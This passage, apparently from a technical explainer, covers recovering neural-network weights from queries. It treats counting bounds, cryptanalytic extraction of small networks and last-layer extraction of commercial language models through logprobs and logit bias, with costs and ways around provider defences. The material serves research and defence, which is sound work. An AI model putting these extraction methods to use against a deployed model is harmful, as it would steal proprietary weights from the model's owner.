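Suppose all the weights of the flower classifier are positive numbers below 10 with four decimal places, and the interface returns exact logits. The outsider submits a flower with measurements 1, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and so on. The digits of each logit are the eight weights in its row, written one after another, so this one query reveals all 24 weights. For example, if the first two weights in a row are 1.2345 and 2.3456, the logit starts 1.234523456.

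Reading several weights from one logit works only if each logit arrives with 40 correct digits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven digits, so the outsider would see 1.234523, which contains the first weight and the beginning of the second. The number of digits limits recovery, and the counting argument applies to those digits whatever query the outsider chooses.

Rounding errors can also grow during the reconstruction. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the outsider submits the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). The exact replies differ by 0.001b, which determines b. But if each reply is off by 0.0001, the estimate of b can be off by 0.2. For tanh networks, Grohs and Trödler bound the error in the reconstructed function by a constant times the sum of the error in the replies and any misfit to those replies. They warn that this constant can be large.

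Grohs and Trödler's earlier paper, *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026), considers tanh networks with 15 inputs, 12 layers and 45 neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network has 21,466 weights and biases, so 42,933 exact answers would determine its function. But suppose the interface rounds any output smaller than 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero, a threshold far below the smallest positive number that a 32-bit float can hold. Then, whatever method an outsider uses, even 10⁷¹ answers leave some network of this kind for which the reconstruction is wrong by at least 0.49 at some input.

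The proof uses networks whose output is almost zero everywhere except in one tiny box of inputs. With exact arithmetic, the small nonzero outputs outside the box would reveal where it is. Rounding erases them, so an outsider can find the box only by happening to query a point inside it.

This worst case proves only that rounding can invalidate the guarantee. Recovering an ordinary network trained on real data may be much easier, because its behaviour is probably not confined to a tiny box.

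### Counting bits at a stated precision

The simplest way to repair the entropy argument is to say how precisely the auditor wants to know the weights. Divide the number line into steps of width Δ and ask which step each weight falls in. If Δ is small, the probability of a step is about p(x)Δ. Putting this into the ordinary entropy formula gives, for d weights,

H ≈ h + d log₂(1/Δ)

This is a true entropy, measured in bits. The units of the weights no longer matter, because multiplying the weights and the step by 1,000 raises the first term by as much as it lowers the second.

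A weight drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. For σ = 0.02, this is −3.6 bits. Rounding the weight to steps of 0.0001 adds 13.3 bits, for a total of 9.7 bits per weight.

A billion such weights contain 9.7×10⁹ bits, slightly less than the auditor's year of telemetry. Halving the step width adds one bit per weight, which makes the total slightly more than the telemetry. Whether the weights hold more bits than the auditor has received therefore depends on the precision chosen.

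The entropy of d independent real-valued weights grows by d bits each time the rounding step halves. Alfréd Rényi named this rate of growth the information dimension in 1959. It is 24 for the classifier's weights and 16 for the part of them that logprobs reveal. If a random half of a network's weights are exactly zero, its information dimension is d/2, because finer steps reveal nothing new about a zero. The dimension is zero for weights stored in a computer, because their entropy stops growing once the step is finer than the storage format. Information dimension and the r in Sontag's 2r + 1 both count unknown real numbers, so comparing either with a number of bits requires choosing a precision.

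Researchers have argued over a similar choice before. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information the hidden layers of a small tanh network carry about its input by sorting the neurons' values into 30 bins. The estimates fell during most of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this "compression" and proposed that it helps networks perform well on new data. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU neurons and saw no compression, and the two groups publicly disputed who had measured the information correctly.

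Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a hidden layer in a tanh network without noise preserves everything about the input in the finer digits of its values. The mutual information between the input and the layer is therefore infinite if the inputs are continuous and constant if they are discrete, so it could not have fallen. The changes in the estimates came from the binning, which measured how tightly the neurons' values clustered.

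*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) shows how much the estimate depends on bin size. In an illustration with 512 inputs from four classes, very wide bins group almost everything together and give an estimate near zero. Bins that match the four clusters give about 2 bits, and very narrow bins give about 9 bits, the maximum for 512 inputs.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem by studying networks that round their neuron values while running, so the information can be calculated exactly. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, they found it only in the last one, and only with tanh neurons, so both groups had been partly right.

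The rounding was part of those networks, whereas the analysts chose the 30 bins. The same distinction applies to weights. A 16-bit format determines which values a stored weight can take, so the entropy of the file is well defined. An analyst who rounds weights to the nearest 0.0001 needs some other justification for that step, such as evidence that smaller errors would not affect the model's behaviour.

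### How close a reconstruction can get

Rate-distortion theory avoids choosing a step. It asks how small the average error can be when the reconstruction relies on only B bits.

Let D be the mean squared error per weight, meaning the average of the squared differences between the true weights and the reconstructed ones. By the data-processing inequality, the reconstruction θ̂ carries at most B bits about the weights θ, so

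B ≥ I(θ; θ̂) = h(θ) − h(θ | θ̂)

For someone who has the reconstruction, the only remaining uncertainty is the error. Among all errors with mean square D, independent Gaussian ones have the highest differential entropy, (d/2) log₂(2πeD), so h(θ | θ̂) cannot exceed that. If the weights are themselves independent Gaussians with variance σ², then h(θ) is (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²). Subtracting and rearranging gives

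D ≥ σ² · 2^(−2B/d)

Differential entropy is harmless here because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the units cancel.

With no data, the best guess for every weight is the average, and the mean squared error is the variance σ². Each additional bit per weight can divide the error by at most four. The table gives the smallest share of the variance that could remain after the auditor uses different records.

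| What the auditor has | A billion weights | A trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-token answers | 99.998% | More than 99.9999% |
| A week of telemetry | 76% | 99.97% |
| A year of telemetry | 0.00008% | 98.6% |
| A century of telemetry | Practically zero | 25% |

For a trillion weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a year of perfectly informative telemetry would reduce the typical error from 0.0200 to 0.0199. Halving the error variance would take about 50 years. For a billion weights, the bound would allow a nearly perfect reconstruction within a year, though it doesn't show that one is possible.

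Unlike the limits on guessing every weight exactly, the formula applies to partial recovery. If the year's telemetry were copies of 16-bit weights, it would cover 0.063% of a trillion-weight model and remove about that share of the variance. Spreading the same bits over all the weights could in principle remove up to 1.4% of the variance, which would still leave almost all of it.

A copy of the model can still be good when the error in its weights is large. Suppose the 24 weights of the flower classifier are independent Gaussians, and an outsider has worked out the 16 differences exactly. The outsider's best guess is then that the three weights for each measurement average zero. That guess misses one third of the variance in the weights, but the copy returns the right logprobs for every flower. To put a limit on how well someone can copy a model's behaviour, we would have to measure the error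 in the copy's outputs instead of its weights.

The bound also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which is stronger than it looks. It says that the weights are independent, that they all have the same variance, and that the auditor knows nothing else about them. For an auditor who has an earlier version of the model, σ² should be the variance of the changes, which may be far smaller. If the weights depend on one another, bits about some of them also help with the rest. For weights with any joint density, the same derivation gives

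D ≥ 2^(2(h − B)/d) / (2πe)

where h is the differential entropy of all the weights together, given what the auditor already knows. Dependence lowers h and weakens the bound.

A histogram of the weights cannot show whether the assumption holds. Before training, software usually sets the weights with a random number generator that starts from a short seed. A trillion of these weights can follow a bell curve and pass every ordinary test of independence. But if the seed is 64 bits long, an auditor who knows the software needs only those 64 bits to reproduce them all.

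## Small networks whose weights were recovered from queries

In 2020, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reported recovering all 100,480 weights of a network that reads handwritten digits, using only its outputs. The recovery took about three million queries and less than an hour, and no weight was off by more than about 1.4 billionths.

Outputs can therefore reveal weights almost completely, at least under favourable conditions. In this case, the outsider knew the architecture (the number of layers and the number of neurons in each), could submit any input, and received the raw output as a 64-bit number. The network also used ReLU neurons, which the method requires. Later work has relaxed most of these conditions, though usually one or two at a time and on networks far smaller than language models.

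### Why bends reveal weights

A ReLU neuron is on when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is positive, and off otherwise. While no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. A graph of the output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend is where a neuron switches on or off.

Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 2 and −1. Its bias is −1, and it feeds the network's output with a weight of 3. Its contribution to the output is

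3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The neuron contributes nothing on one side of the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. On the other side, its contribution rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of x₂, so the slopes of the output change by 6 and −3 at the line. The other neurons do not switch there, so their slopes cancel when we take the difference between the two sides. The change therefore comes from this neuron alone, however many others the network has. The ratio of the two changes, 2 to −1, gives the direction of the neuron's weights, and the position of the line gives the bias on the same scale.

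One bit is still missing. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) bend at the same place and by the same amount, because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

and z has no bend. So the bend does not show on which side of the line the neuron is active. In general, the 2020 method could settle these signs only by trying every combination, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ of them. The missing information was only 256 bits. The obstacle was computing time, which the counting argument ignores.

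In the input space, the surfaces where deeper neurons switch bend wherever an earlier neuron switches. But anyone who knows the first layer's weights can calculate its outputs for any query, and in the space of those outputs the second layer's surfaces are flat. The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn, although errors carry over from one layer to the next.

An interface that returns only the top label still exposes some of the bends. The border between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. It is flat where no neuron switches and usually changes direction where one does. Querying labels can therefore locate the border and its corners, but it reveals nothing about bends that no border crosses.

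### What no query can reveal

The order of the neurons and their positive scale can't be recovered from queries because of the symmetries of ReLU networks. This ambiguity is small compared with the information in the weights. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders, so specifying the order takes log₂ 4,096!, or about 43,000 bits. If the layer also has 4,096 inputs, it contains 16.8 million weights, or 2.7×10⁸ bits at 16 bits each. The bits needed for the order are 0.016% of that total. Rescaling leaves one number per neuron unknown, which adds at most 65,536 bits.

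Some networks have further ambiguities. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) points out that two neurons with identical weights and biases are indistinguishable from a single merged neuron. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights could be anything, and a neuron that never switches between active and inactive produces no bend in the network's output.

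Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, connect this kind of ambiguity to what networks can learn. Their simplest example has one input and one hidden neuron:

γ + δ S(α + βx)

Here S is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. If δ = 0, the output is γ for every input, so no query can reveal α or β. Without γ and δ, the formula is logistic regression, whose parameters are identifiable.

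If the average outcome depends on the input at all, the best-fitting neural network provably predicts better than a constant guess. But for any smooth model with identifiable parameters, under some technical conditions, the best fit to some real pattern is a constant. Logistic regression, for example, misses a pattern in which "yes" is slightly more likely for both very high and very low inputs than for those in between. The models without identifiable parameters are the more flexible ones here, although statisticians usually want parameters to be identifiable.

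*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that stacking layers creates ambiguities that none of the layers has by itself. For example, if one neuron computes h = ReLU(x) and passes it to a second that computes ReLU(h − 2), the output is zero until x reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 1. The first neuron's bend, at x = 0, never appears in the output because the second neuron outputs zero there. Changing the neurons to h = ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(h − 3) leaves every output the same, even though this neither reorders nor rescales the neurons.

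Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that, for typical weights in a network with two hidden layers, the outputs determine the surface in input space where a first-layer neuron switches on or off, provided that some second-layer neuron is active somewhere on that surface. They also construct networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking a deep network two layers at a time cannot establish that queries determine its weights.

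### From raw outputs to labels

Canales-Martínez and colleagues found ways to determine each neuron's sign from the outputs, which avoids the search through 2²⁵⁶ combinations. They tested this on a network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 weights. They estimate that finding all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

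That experiment recovered only the 2,048 signs, at one bit each, while the network's 1.2 million weights would fill about 40 million bits at 32 bits each. The paper relies on the 2020 method for the rest, so its evidence that the signs are no longer an obstacle is stronger than its evidence that anyone had recovered all the weights.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on interfaces that return only the top label. Earlier label-only attacks had recovered networks with at most four hidden neurons. This one was applied to a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights, and it recovered the weights to 18 or more bits of precision in most cases.

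However, this proof of concept used information that an outsider would not have. The software calculated the tilt of the class borders from the network's own weights instead of measuring it through queries. At each layer, it also assumed that the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The running time excluded grouping the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks. The results are good evidence that the class borders contain enough information to determine the weights, but they do not show that someone with access only to labels could complete the recovery.

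The title's "polynomial time" means that the work required grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that the attack meets this limit in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The claim assumes that a reasonable number of queries is enough to see every neuron switch between active and inactive. In accurate trained networks, they found neurons that were almost always active, and the number of queries needed to see some of them switch grew exponentially with depth.

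A neuron that is always on affects every later layer, and Ito and colleagues show that leaving it out causes substantial errors and can stop the recovery altogether. A neuron that is always off can be left out safely because it contributes nothing. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had seen always-on neurons only in freshly initialised networks, never in trained ones, and expected the next layer to absorb their effect. The findings may differ because the two groups tested different networks, and the problem probably matters more in deeper networks.

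As a remedy, Ito and colleagues also propose inferring the effect of such a neuron from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy produces the same outputs as the original as long as those neurons stay in their usual state, though its weights may differ.

Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026) demonstrated a full recovery of deep networks with trained weights from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, so at most 96 hidden neurons. The method recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The paper notes that Carlini and colleagues had by then added their own label-only demonstration, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

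Other work does not assume that the outsider knows the architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the number of layers, their widths and the weights of ReLU networks that return raw outputs. A wrong guess about a layer's width leaves detectable inconsistencies in the recovered weights. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) studies the same question for convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. Keeping the architecture secret therefore seems to offer these small networks little protection.

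### Smooth activations and the NIST study

Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU. These functions look like ReLU with the corner rounded off, so the output curves gradually where a ReLU network's output would bend sharply. The curvature depends on the same weights as the bends.

Suppose a hidden layer has neurons with incoming weights wⱼ and biases bⱼ, and one of the outputs is the sum of aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where φ is the smooth function. The second derivatives of that output form a matrix, called the Hessian:

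H(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ″(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

Each neuron contributes to the Hessian a matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ, which depends only on its incoming weights, multiplied by a number that varies with the input and the choice of output. Different Hessians are therefore different linear combinations of the same matrices, and enough of them can reveal those matrices. The sign of wⱼ is again lost, because wⱼ and −wⱼ give the same matrix.

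Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested weight recovery from queries at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. They trained small image classifiers with the transformer design used in language models, and targeted a feed-forward block in each with 64 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 64 outputs. Measuring the curvature around a single input took 2 × 64² + 1 = 8,193 queries.

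Alignment, the absolute cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weight directions, measured the accuracy of the recovery. An alignment of 1 is perfect, and two random directions in 64 dimensions have an alignment of about 0.1. Alignment averaged 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, which correspond to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees.

This recovery is much coarser than the one from 2020. Even when scaled to the best length, a direction with an alignment of 0.92 misses about 16% of the squared size of the weights. By the rate-distortion formula, capturing the other 84% takes only about 1.3 bits per weight. The method also recovers only directions, so the lengths and signs of the incoming weights, the biases and the block's entire second layer remain unknown.

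Hasan and Vassilev then kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted the rest of the block to another 12,000 replies. They replaced the original classifier's block with this substitute and left the other parts unchanged. The modified classifier's predictions matched the original's on more than 92% of images.

The study's main limitation is that it assumes an outsider can feed any 64 numbers into a block in the middle of the network and read its raw outputs. An ordinary user submits an image or text and sees only the model's final output. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that the stronger access could arise when a model's parts run as separate services.

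Output precision also matters, because measuring curvature means subtracting nearly equal outputs. If the inputs are a distance h apart and each output is off by ε, the error in the curvature can reach 4ε/h². For h = 0.01, that is 40,000 times the error in each output. A larger h reduces the error but averages the curvature over a wider region, so the estimate misses finer changes.

Shi and Fu (2026) studied networks closer to current language models in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They worked on feed-forward blocks from the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each hidden unit in these blocks multiplies the results of two sets of weights. An earlier 2026 method by Asselineau and colleagues handles GELU and SiLU networks but not this multiplication.

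For six Qwen layers running in high-precision arithmetic, the copies' outputs had a median error of less than 0.001%. These tests covered all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. In four tests with lower-precision arithmetic, including BF16, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the copies reproduced every stored weight.

Shi and Fu also queried the blocks in isolation, and they write that nobody has worked out how to obtain a block's responses from the model's final outputs. Text adds another difficulty because detecting bends and curvature requires slight changes to the input, but a language model's user submits tokens, which have no intermediate values. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023.

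### Queries used and queries needed

None of these recoveries exceeds the counting bound. We can check this for the 2020 experiments using the reported number of queries and largest error in any weight. If the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, specifying a weight to within 2⁻³⁰ takes 30 bits, and a 64-bit reply supplies at most 64 bits.

| Weights in the network | Largest error in a weight | Fewest replies the bound allows | Replies used |
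|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 2⁻³⁶ | About 120 | 66,000 |
| 4,020 | 2⁻³⁹·⁷ | 2,500 | 370,000 |
| 25,120 | 2⁻³⁰·² | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| 100,480 | 2⁻²⁹·⁴ | 46,000 | 3.0 million |

The experiments used between 50 and 550 times the minimum number of queries. Much of the excess is probably repetition, since replies from the same flat piece of the function mostly repeat the same information. The experiments also used many queries to find the bends.

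Recovering the largest of these networks took about 30 replies per weight. Even if the method worked on a model with a trillion weights, it would need 30 trillion exact replies at that rate, or nearly a million a second for a year. The auditor in our earlier example had only 1,000 replies of one token each.

Labels carry far less information. A label from ten classes contains at most log₂ 10 bits, or 3.32, so recovering a million independent 32-bit weights takes at least

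32,000,000 / 3.32 ≈ 9.6 million

labels, or about 10⁷. For 935,370 weights at 18 bits each, the minimum is 5.1 million. The real minimum is likely to be higher, because queries close to a border between two classes nearly always return one of those two labels, which is worth at most one bit.

Carlini and colleagues report examining a few thousand corners of the class borders for the first layer and up to millions for later ones. Finding one corner takes many labels. The network has 3,072 inputs, so the tilt of a border consists of 3,071 numbers. Measuring each to 18 bits, at one bit per label, would take at least 55,000 labels. Measuring the tilt afresh at each of a million corners would take 55 billion labels, more than 10,000 times the minimum of 5.1 million. This estimate is rough, because knowledge of the earlier layers could make some of the measurements unnecessary, but it suggests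 why calculating the tilt from the known weights was such a valuable shortcut.

The NIST study needed only 8,193 queries because each reply contained 64 numbers, for a total of 524,352. It used these to estimate the directions of 8,192 weights to a little over one bit each. The low query count is therefore consistent with the bound, but it is weak evidence of what someone could learn from 8,193 labels or tokens.

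### Why agreement is not recovery

As the copied house-number network illustrated, matching predictions are weak evidence that a copy's weights match the original's. Counting bits shows how weak.

Suppose a copy of the 935,370-weight network gives the right label on all 5,000 images in a test. At 18 bits per weight, the network has 2^(16.8 million) possible settings. The 5,000 images can be labeled in at most 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 2^16,600, so on average at least 2^(16.8 million − 16,600) settings produce each set of labels. The test can supply at most 0.1% of the bits needed to identify the original weights.

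Some of those settings are the original network with its neurons reordered or rescaled, but these symmetries explain only part of the gap. Different settings can also give different outputs on inputs the test leaves out. Even close agreement on every possible input would not guarantee similar weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite a theorem that two networks can compute nearly the same function even when no weights that produce the first function are close to any weights that produce the second.

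In an October 2026 study, Biswas and colleagues first recovered the directions of hidden neurons' weights, then searched for the signs, and then fitted the rest of the copy to the original's labels. In 40 runs on their two smallest networks, the finished copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 held-out inputs. The earlier stages had access to gradients, hidden neurons' values and the original weights, so these runs did not recover the networks from labels alone.

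Without access to the original weights, the sign search got more signs wrong. The final agreement was still high, presumably because the later fitting adjusted other weights to compensate. Agreement alone would therefore not have shown that the recovery was worse.

Agreement can also be low when the recovery has partly succeeded. Even with accurate weight directions, a copy classifies poorly unless its signs, scales, biases and output layer are consistent with one another. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the copies that Biswas and colleagues built from recovered directions agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Copies trained on the originals' answers without those directions agreed even less often.

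## Language models behind an interface

The methods that recovered small networks require the user to submit chosen numbers and change them slightly, which a language model's user cannot do. In early 2024, two groups nevertheless extracted information about the last layer of OpenAI's models through ordinary paid access. They did not need to control the numbers entering that layer, because its output is far longer than its input.

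### Why the last layer is exposed

A language model converts a prompt into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. As in the flower classifier, the last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to produce the logits. W has h columns and one row per token in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to a configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

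Suppose a much smaller model has four tokens and a width of 2. The table shows its matrix and the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (1, 2) | Prompt B, g = (3, 1) | Prompt C, g = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 2 |

An outsider sees only the logits. The logits for prompt C are 0.8 times those for A plus 0.4 times those for B, and the logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for A and B. Each logit vector has four entries, but together the vectors span only two dimensions, so the outsider can infer that the model's hidden width is two.

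For a real model, the outsider collects the logits for more than h prompts, where h is the model's hidden dimension, and counts how many of the resulting lists are linearly independent. Rounding errors hide exact linear dependence, so they use a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and gives a singular value for the strength of the data along each one. The singular values drop sharply after the first h.

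The same data nearly determine W. In the example, the logits for A and B form a matrix equal to W times a 2 × 2 matrix of hidden vectors. With the flower classifier, the outsider could cancel out the layer's inputs because they were known. Here the hidden vectors are unknown, so the outsider learns W only up to multiplication by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, or an h × h matrix in general.

Logprobs work nearly as well as logits, since the differences between tokens are the same in both. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the logprobs of h + 1 suitable tokens determine the final hidden vector up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, even though the vector itself never leaves the machine.

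This structure also makes most of a full list of logits redundant. Once an outsider knows which subspace the logits lie in, 4,096 of Llama's 128,256 logits (about 3%) determine the rest.

### The recoveries of 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a chosen amount, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. A large bias brought unlikely tokens into the top five, and subtracting the bias gave their original logits relative to a common reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the relative logits of every token for a prompt.

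| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage. After they solved for the unknown h × h matrix, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the open models they tested, guessing weights at random gave an error of about 0.02. If OpenAI's weights were of similar size, the recovery captured roughly 5 bits per weight, much less than a full copy of the weights would contain.

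For five of six open models, the method found the width exactly or to within one. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it found 757 because the model's hidden vectors filled only that many dimensions at the default precision. The remaining 11 dimensions appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, with much smaller singular values. An outsider who sees rounded outputs therefore measures how many dimensions the model uses appreciably, which may be less than its full width.

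In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently applied the same idea to gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would only have raised the estimate. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference. The guess is plausible, but the measurement alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

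They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active weights, since most known models of that width have about that many. That inference is weaker, because width does not determine the number of layers, and some designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues alerted them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, which blocked the method that needed the fewest queries. A user could still estimate logits by adjusting the biases and observing which token the model output. Carlini and colleagues reached 18 bits of precision this way, using 3.7 queries per logit.

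They also applied a version of the counting argument to this restricted interface. If a query can bias 300 tokens, the answer carries about log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. Determining a logit between −100 and 0 to 18 binary places takes about 24.6 bits, and therefore at least 3.0 queries. Their method came close to this limit.

However, the limit assumes that the logits are independent, which is false once the outsider knows the subspace. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the limit is about 300,000 queries per prompt. But 4,096 of the logits determine the rest, and finding those at 3.7 queries each would take only about 15,000 queries. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out this saving and warned that providers could not rely on such searches being inefficient.

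Providers have since restricted access further. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs, and only for a few models through workarounds, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned logprobs under some settings and errors under others. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor custom temperatures.

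If an interface hides logprobs, a user can in principle still estimate token probabilities by sampling replies to the same prompt many times. But estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million samples. For a model with a width of 4,096, doing this for 4,097 prompts would take about 400 billion replies. Hiding logprobs therefore offers substantial protection in practice, even though it doesn't make the last layer unidentifiable.

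Another defence is to keep returning scores but add noise to them. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested this on the open model Mistral-7B in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*. Fresh noise in every reply is a poor defence because an outsider can repeat a prompt and average the noise away, which took about 40 repetitions in their tests. They instead made the noise depend on the hidden vector and a secret key, so that repeating a prompt gives the same noise.

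Adding noise directly to the logits lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 57.8% to between 44.8% and 55.3%. A version that first reshaped the logits, to protect the order of the likeliest tokens, scored 56.6% and resisted every attack tested. But it changed the probabilities far more than most of the plain noise did, so they would mislead anyone using them as a measure of confidence. The main test of text quality used a temperature of 0.1, so it is weak evidence about quality at ordinary temperatures.

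### What perfect logits leave unknown

Even someone with exact logits for every prompt could not determine W completely. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last layer, so the possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and its shape shows how W stretches each direction. Carlini and colleagues show that fitting this ellipsoid determines the unknown h × h matrix up to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

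The rotation itself cannot be recovered. Suppose the hidden vector is (3, 4) and a token's row in W is (1, 2), which gives a logit of 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and the logit is again 8 + 3 = 11. The hidden vector's length is still 5, so the rescaling step has the same effect. Rotating the hidden space throughout the network, and adjusting every layer that reads from it or writes to it, changes no output, so it is a symmetry like reordering neurons.

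In h dimensions, a rotation has h(h − 1)/2 independent numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560

or about 8.4 million. The output layer has 128,256 × 4,096 weights, about 525 million, so the rotation accounts for only 1.6% of the layer's dimensions. If the outsider has logprobs instead of logits, another 4,096 numbers remain unknown, just as eight did for the flower classifier.

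Fitting the ellipsoid is much harder than finding the width. For a width of 4,096, it requires about 8.4 million prompts and solving a system of equations with as many unknowns. Carlini and colleagues considered this prohibitive for large models and demonstrated it on Pythia-14M, a very small model. Their practical method leaves the whole h × h matrix unknown, which is 16.8 million numbers for Llama.

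They also note that storing weights in 4 or 8 bits could break the symmetry. A rotated matrix usually contains values that the storage format cannot represent, so in principle an outsider could look for the rotation that makes every weight fit the format. Renumbering the hidden dimensions would still go undetected, because it moves the values without changing them. No efficient general method is known for this type of search, though particular cases may be easier.

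The rotation does little to protect the model, because a copy rotated consistently throughout would work just as well. The greater obstacle is that most of the weights are outside the output layer. Course slides from Tsinghua University give Llama 3.1 8B 8.03 billion weights, so the output layer holds 6.5% of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives widths for the larger versions that imply smaller shares, about 1.5% for the model with 70 billion weights and 0.5% for the one with 405 billion.

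### How noise affects the recovery

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested the width measurement and the ellipsoid fit on an artificial model of width 64. Khilar added random noise of various sizes to the logits, which had a typical size of about 1. The gap in the table is the 64th singular value divided by the 65th.

| Noise in each logit | Width found | Gap | Typical error in W, up to rotation |
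|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

Increasing the noise tenfold makes the gap about ten times smaller and the error in W about ten times larger. The width can still be recovered when the noise is as large as the logits, so Khilar describes its recovery as robust.

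That robustness may not carry over to real models. In the tests by Boyle and colleagues, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a quarter of Mistral-7B's logits hid the model's width. A likely reason is that a trained model uses some hidden dimensions much less than others, as GPT-2 Small does, and noise obscures those first. The two experiments also used logits of different sizes, so their noise levels are not directly comparable.

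### Below the last layer

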